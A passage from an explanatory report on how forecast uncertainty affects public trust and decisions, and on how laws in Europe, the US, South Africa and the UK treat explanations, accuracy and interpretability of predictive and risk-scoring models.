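| After the first forecast | 0.03 points further from the bank's |
| After a miss of any kind | No clear difference |
| After an unlucky miss | 0.05 points closer |
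| After a large unlucky miss | 0.12 points closer |
| After a large unlucky miss with inflation too high | 0.25 points closer |
| After the updated forecast | No clear difference |

Point forecasts influenced people more at first, but only trivially, while fan charts had a much larger advantage after the worst misses. McMahon and colleagues compare fan charts to an insurance policy and calculate that their benefit after large unlucky misses is about five times their initial disadvantage.

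The comparison to insurance is fair, but it implies that the benefit depends on how often forecasts miss badly. If only the worst kind of miss counted, it would have to follow about one forecast in eight for the 0.25-point gain to offset the regular loss of 0.03 points. According to the paper's conclusion, the benefit also lasts after the updated forecast, but the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

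Matching the central bank's prediction was a sensible goal in this experiment because the researchers had made its forecasts the best possible. A real central bank can be biased, in which case people may be right to move away from its forecast after a miss.

Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident. Participants had to give a range that would almost certainly contain the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them chose one narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates, which leaves out half of the outcomes. Fans covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that middle half. Fans covering 70% had no clear effect at first. An agency that wants people to understand how uncertain the future is should therefore publish fans that cover nearly all outcomes.

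These results raise doubts about the decision to drop fan charts. The Bank accepted Bernanke's recommendations two years before it published this test, in which the public read fan charts better than most of the alternatives. McMahon and colleagues advise central banks not to give up such charts without a suitable replacement. But they report no results for scenarios, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the Bank chose well. They also didn't ask people to explain why inflation might differ from the forecast, which is what Lombardelli thinks fan charts fail to convey. Nor could they test Bernanke's complaint that the public doesn't look at the charts, because their paid participants had to.

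### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Whether people do seems to depend on how officials express it. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment. Some saw a numerical range around the figure, and others were told only in words that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

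This work is better evidence that openness does little harm than that it can promote trust, which is what McMahon and colleagues cite it for. It also concerned figures about the present, whereas a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong, and the Bank's experiment suggests that openness matters most at that point.

Telling people that the evidence itself is weak has a larger effect. Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested this in two randomised experiments with 2,140 Americans, who saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low-quality trusted the information about 0.25 standard deviations less than people told nothing about its quality. They also thought eye protection was less effective. In one experiment, they were less likely to say they would use eye protection than people told that the evidence was high-quality.

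People who read nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much like those who read that it was high. So an agency that doesn't disclose that its evidence is weak may receive more trust than it should. A drop in trust is the right response to weak evidence, but it is a problem for a health agency that needs people to take an easy precaution before better evidence arrives.

The difference between the two sets of results makes sense. Readers can still use a number when a range shows how far off it might be, but a label such as "low quality" gives them a reason to rely on it less without indicating how much less.

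### Do people make better decisions with probabilities?

What people do with a forecast matters more than whether they trust it. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) ran three experiments in which participants managed a road maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature, and others also saw an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty.

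Participants who received the uncertainty estimate made better decisions. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, participants who received only a single temperature became reluctant to act on them, and the uncertainty estimate reduced this effect. McMahon and colleagues found something similar with inflation. The result is more credible because the tasks and measures were so different.

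Joslyn and LeClerc also tried giving people a recommendation, much like an official warning. Advice alone did not improve people's decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate worked best. A mayor may therefore be able to tell people both what to do and what the odds are.

Participants in these experiments made the same choice repeatedly, with known costs and quick feedback, whereas the people of Grand Forks had one decision to make about a flood larger than any in the town's records.

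### What scientists offer and what officials want

After the flood, the Weather Service's review team asked people along the river how they would like to receive forecasts. Some wanted a single best estimate. Some wanted a range, but only if it was narrow, such as two feet. Others wanted a range but said they would use only the highest value, and a few asked for a full set of probabilities.

Officials may ask for a range as narrow as two feet because they need a forecast precise enough to plan with, but a forecaster can honestly give one only if the river is that predictable. At East Grand Forks during the 1997 flood, ice, bridges and the very flat riverbed made the river's level vary by as much as six feet at the same rate of flow.

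The scientists on the review team disagreed too, so the team recommended only one immediate change to the forecasts, which was to publish the flow of water as well as its height. For the longer term, it wanted the Weather Service to estimate the probability of each river level and to work out with users how to present those probabilities.

### Does stated uncertainty invite delay or selective reading?

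Critics of publishing uncertainty fear that officials will treat it as a reason to wait, or pick whichever end of a range suits them. There is good evidence that people misread ranges. They took the two Grand Forks figures as limits, as readers of the Bank's early charts did with the shaded band. Some also said they would use only the top of a range. That may be sensible for someone building a levee, since a levee that is too low does far more harm than one that is too high. It becomes a problem when the top of the range is too low, or when preparing for it takes money from something more urgent.

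The evidence on whether publishing uncertainty delays action is weaker and mixed. Interested parties do exploit doubt. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco company wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry used doubt to hold off regulation for decades. But the industry had a strong incentive to create doubt even where scientists had little, so hiding real uncertainty would not have stopped it.

Grand Forks offers some support for the critics, since a definite number can prompt an agency to act when a vague warning does not. The first forecast that February described the flood risk only as "severe". The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences, asked for numbers, and the Weather Service's figures helped the Corps obtain $8 million and start work early.

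Forecasting a single number later delayed decisions. As the river rose, the Weather Service lifted its forecast from 50 feet on 14 April to 54 feet on the evening of 18 April, usually by half a foot or a foot at a time. Crews kept preparing to add one more foot to the emergency levees, until it was too late to switch to protecting the buildings and higher neighbourhoods they might still have saved. A forecast of 50 feet with a substantial chance of 54 would have given them a reason to switch days earlier.

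None of the experiments described here tested whether real officials postpone decisions when they receive probabilities. In the closest evidence, from Joslyn and LeClerc, participants acted more readily when action was worthwhile. The worry that officials will delay is therefore plausible but poorly supported, and it applies most to vague statements that a forecast is "uncertain". A forecaster can make delay harder to justify by giving the probability of the event that matters, such as water topping the levees, and the last date on which the town can still act.

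## What do laws and official rules require?

Most laws on predictive models concern decisions about individuals, and they usually require an explanation. Some also set standards for accuracy. Requirements to state uncertainty appear mainly in guidance for government analysts. No jurisdiction appears to require an agency to use an interpretable model whenever one performs as well as a black box.

### Automated decisions in Europe

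Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

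This rule can also apply to companies that sell scores, even when someone else makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The rule may still not cover a judge or caseworker who actually weighs a score against other evidence.

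In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what people must be told about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that assessed her said only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores for comparison.

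The CJEU took a different approach:

- CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a description of every step, because most people could not understand it.
- A company cannot avoid explaining its model by pointing out how complicated it is.
- It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.
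- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

This ruling does not require an interpretable model, and using one is not enough to comply. A company could not just send CK the dozens of curves in a large GAM, though it could use them to write a true explanation. It could also use a black box if it gave an explanation that reflects what the model did. A LIME explanation that relies on different inputs from those the model used would seem not to meet that requirement. The Court was more accepting of explanations that tell people what would have changed the result, which Rudin considers incomplete.

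The right can also be slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get her explanation.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI uses it classifies as high-risk. These include credit scoring, school admissions, eligibility for public benefits, and some police assessments of whether a person will commit a crime.

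The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* goes further, saying that developers should design these systems so that users can understand how they work. But recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret the Act, and they do not create duties of their own. Article 13 does require information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A developer could probably comply by providing a black box with clear instructions and a good account of its limits.

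Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too heavily on machines. The apartment experiments suggest that showing them a formula would not be enough to meet these requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must declare how it measured this. The article does not require calibrated probabilities or a margin of error. A developer could declare a good AUC without mentioning that the scores were badly calibrated for some groups, as Wisconsin's dropout scores were. Article 13 might require the developer to disclose this, since the instructions must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

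The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to have the organisation that made a decision explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions in which a person made the final choice. BEUC, a European consumer group that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

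Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in credit and education, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. A document published by the German Bundestag explains that the European Commission had found in its consultations that countries were late in appointing authorities and technical standards were missing.

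Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the postponed parts of the Act listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed. Courts may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Secret scores in American courts

American courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned that COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, rated Loomis high risk. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score's accuracy while the company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret.

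In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who had challenged the use of a risk score at his sentencing. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies had questioned whether it treats minority defendants fairly.

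Checking the answers entered into COMPAS can reveal a wrong input, but not whether the tool gives an input too much or too little weight. The warnings don't quantify the tool's uncertainty, so a judge who reads that it is untested in Wisconsin still does not know whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017.

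### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have stricter duties than Wisconsin's courts. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. A lender may generally count an applicant's age in a score only if it has statistically validated the scoring system and continues to revalidate it.

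Even a fully readable points score can leave some doubt about the main reason for a decision. Suppose a lender requires 80 points and an applicant gets 60.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 32 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 82 | 90 |

The applicant lost the most points on debts (12) compared with people who just passed, but on payment history (15) compared with all applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts both methods. SHAP values depend on the comparison group in much the same way, but anyone can check the arithmetic of a points score.

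In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one.

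This guidance came close to requiring interpretable models for credit, but guidance is much easier to undo than a law. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, but lenders now have less guidance on whether a LIME or SHAP explanation is accurate enough.

### An unfair rule that anyone could understand

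South Africa pays a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month (roughly $20) to adults who cannot support themselves. An automated system checks applicants against government databases, such as tax and student aid records, and queries their banks about how much money they received. Anyone who received more than R624 in a month is refused.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa found both checks unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check counted every deposit as income, even money an applicant was holding for someone else. People who appealed could not submit new evidence. Twala also objected that people could apply only online, although many had no smartphone or computer.

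The government argued that it needed automated checks to prevent fraud in such a large programme, and that counting only regular income could cost up to R60 billion more a year. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but held that the state may not use them to save money by excluding eligible people.

The ruling concerned a bank check that was simpler than Rudin's rule list for re-arrest, not a black box. Replacing the check with another interpretable model would not have helped anyone if the new model used the same data. Applicants needed correct records, a sensible definition of income and a way to submit evidence. The case may still set a precedent for more complex systems. Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* explains that the Global Center on AI Governance has joined the appeal as a friend of the court, and that its lawyers argue that automated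 decision-making without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills, and the Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so the roughly eight million people who receive the grant do not yet know which rules will apply.

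### Official guidance on uncertainty

None of these laws gives people a right to know how uncertain a prediction is. Rules for the analysts who advise governments do require them to report that uncertainty.

In 2012 the British government cancelled the award of a major rail contract after finding mistakes in its calculations. Officials had worked out how much money each bidder should set aside in case passenger revenue fell short, but their figures left out inflation. The affair cost taxpayers at least £50 million. It led to a review of government models and, in 2015, to the Aqua Book, the Treasury's guidance on analysis for policy.

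The Aqua Book says analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, "uncertainty-managed" and robust. Analysts have to identify, manage and communicate uncertainty at every stage, so that the official who asked for the analysis knows how far to rely on it. They should also test a model more thoroughly when more depends on it. The Aqua Book does not tell them to choose a simple model, and it does not give the public a right to see an uncertainty range.

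Circular A-4, White House guidance from 2003, tells American agencies to present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any regulation with economic effects of $1 billion or more a year. The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration ordered its return in 2025. The circular applies only to the executive branch, so it would not have required the Congressional Budget Office to give a margin of error for the 2010 health care law.

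Intelligence agencies have their own scale for probabilities, but no comparable rule covers risk scores for individuals. So a minister may receive a range for the cost of a welfare programme, while the caseworkers who run it receive a score for each family with no range.

### Has anyone adopted Rudin's proposals?

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, and her weaker one would require reporting how accurate interpretable methods are. None of the rules described so far does either.

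| Rule | Interpretable model | Explanation | Uncertainty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Yes, for automated decisions | No | Personal data must be correct |
| AI Act | No, but users must be able to interpret the output | Yes, for high-risk uses | No probabilities or margins | "Appropriate", with declared measures |
| *State v. Loomis* | No | No | Warnings in words | No set level |
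| US credit rules | No | Specific main reasons | No | Validation if the score uses age |
| South African ruling | No | No, but new evidence on appeal | No | Checks must not exclude eligible people |
| Aqua Book | No | For the officials who use the analysis | Yes | Testing in proportion to the risk |

Two other jurisdictions come closer to the stronger proposal. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not let an algorithm alone make a decision about someone unless the body can explain to that person, in detail and in understandable terms, how the algorithm worked. The Council also ruled out algorithms that change their own rules without the body's control and approval. The ruling is stricter than Rudin's proposal in that it applies even if the black box is more accurate, but narrower in that it does not cover decisions an official makes with an algorithm's help.

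A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the data and records used to build or validate a tool that assesses defendants before trial, and lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. Nobody can use trade secrecy to keep this information from the defence. The law would have given Loomis much of what he asked for if he had been facing a bail decision in Idaho. But a developer could comply by publishing a model with thousands of decision trees, which few defence lawyers could follow.

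An annex to the AI Act comes closest to the weaker proposal. Developers of high-risk systems will have to record their main design choices, the reasons for them and any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. They could include how an interpretable model performed, but the Act does not require them to try one, and the record is for regulators, not the public.

### The case for a mandate

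A right to an explanation helps only people who use it. CK pursued a company through the courts for years over a €10 phone contract, and few people would do the same. A rule about which model to use would protect everyone the model scores, including those who never complain. It would also let courts check an explanation against the model.

The rule would also sacrifice little accuracy, because it applies only when performance is equal. American employment law already uses a similar comparison. If a hiring test excludes far more people from one racial group than another, the employer can lose the case by refusing to adopt an alternative that serves its needs with less disparity. Courts therefore have experience comparing selection methods, although in 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

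### Who decides that two models perform equally?

Two models may be equally accurate overall but differ in calibration or in accuracy for one group. Lawmakers would have to choose which measures to compare and how small a difference counts as equal.

They would also have to decide who carries the burden of proof. If exactly one of two models is right for 10% of people, a test would need about 7,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. If the law treated models as equal whenever a test found no clear difference, a small test would favour the interpretable model even if it were less accurate. If the law instead required proof that the models were equally accurate, the seller of a black box could win by supplying too little data to prove it.

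A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping a large set of records that no developer has seen and inviting anyone to submit a model. The AI Act already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, and these could include interpretable models for comparison. This would be harder to do for a small agency with a few hundred cases a year, because there would be too little data to settle the question.

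### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that they would lose their investment if competitors could copy a simple formula. The CJEU's solution, in which a regulator or court sees the secret and decides what to disclose, would also work for a mandate to use interpretable models. Companies would not have to publish the whole model, but the person affected would have to trust the regulator's or court's reading of it instead of checking it themselves.

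The Dutch government kept secret the workings of SyRI, a system that looked for signs of welfare fraud, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to get a better score. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI as a violation of the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

Gaming is a more serious problem for some inputs than for others. Defendants cannot change their age or past offences, and a lender should welcome applicants paying off their debts to raise their scores. The danger is greater when people can change an input without changing the underlying risk, for example by splitting one suspicious payment into several small ones. A law could require fraud and tax models to be interpretable while letting agencies keep them confidential from everyone but an independent auditor, so gaming is more an argument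 against publishing models than against requiring them to be interpretable.

### Would a mandate discourage useful systems?

The deterrent effect that Rudin concedes would probably be strongest for small developers. They might be unable to afford a second model, or to take the risk that a competitor will later build an interpretable one that performs just as well. Agencies might then go back to unaided human judgement, which can be less accurate and is often no easier to explain.

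The duty would probably add little work for tabular data with meaningful variables, where fitting a GAM or a small decision tree is easy. It would add much more for images or weather, where the search for a comparable interpretable model might take years and fail. A law could limit the duty to tabular data and to decisions about liberty, benefits or credit. It could also start with the weaker proposal, which would produce evidence about how often interpretable models match black boxes in real public programmes before anyone had to give up a black box.

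The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, partly for lack of technical standards. To avoid a similar delay, a mandate that depends on "equal performance" would need an agreed way to measure it before the duty begins.
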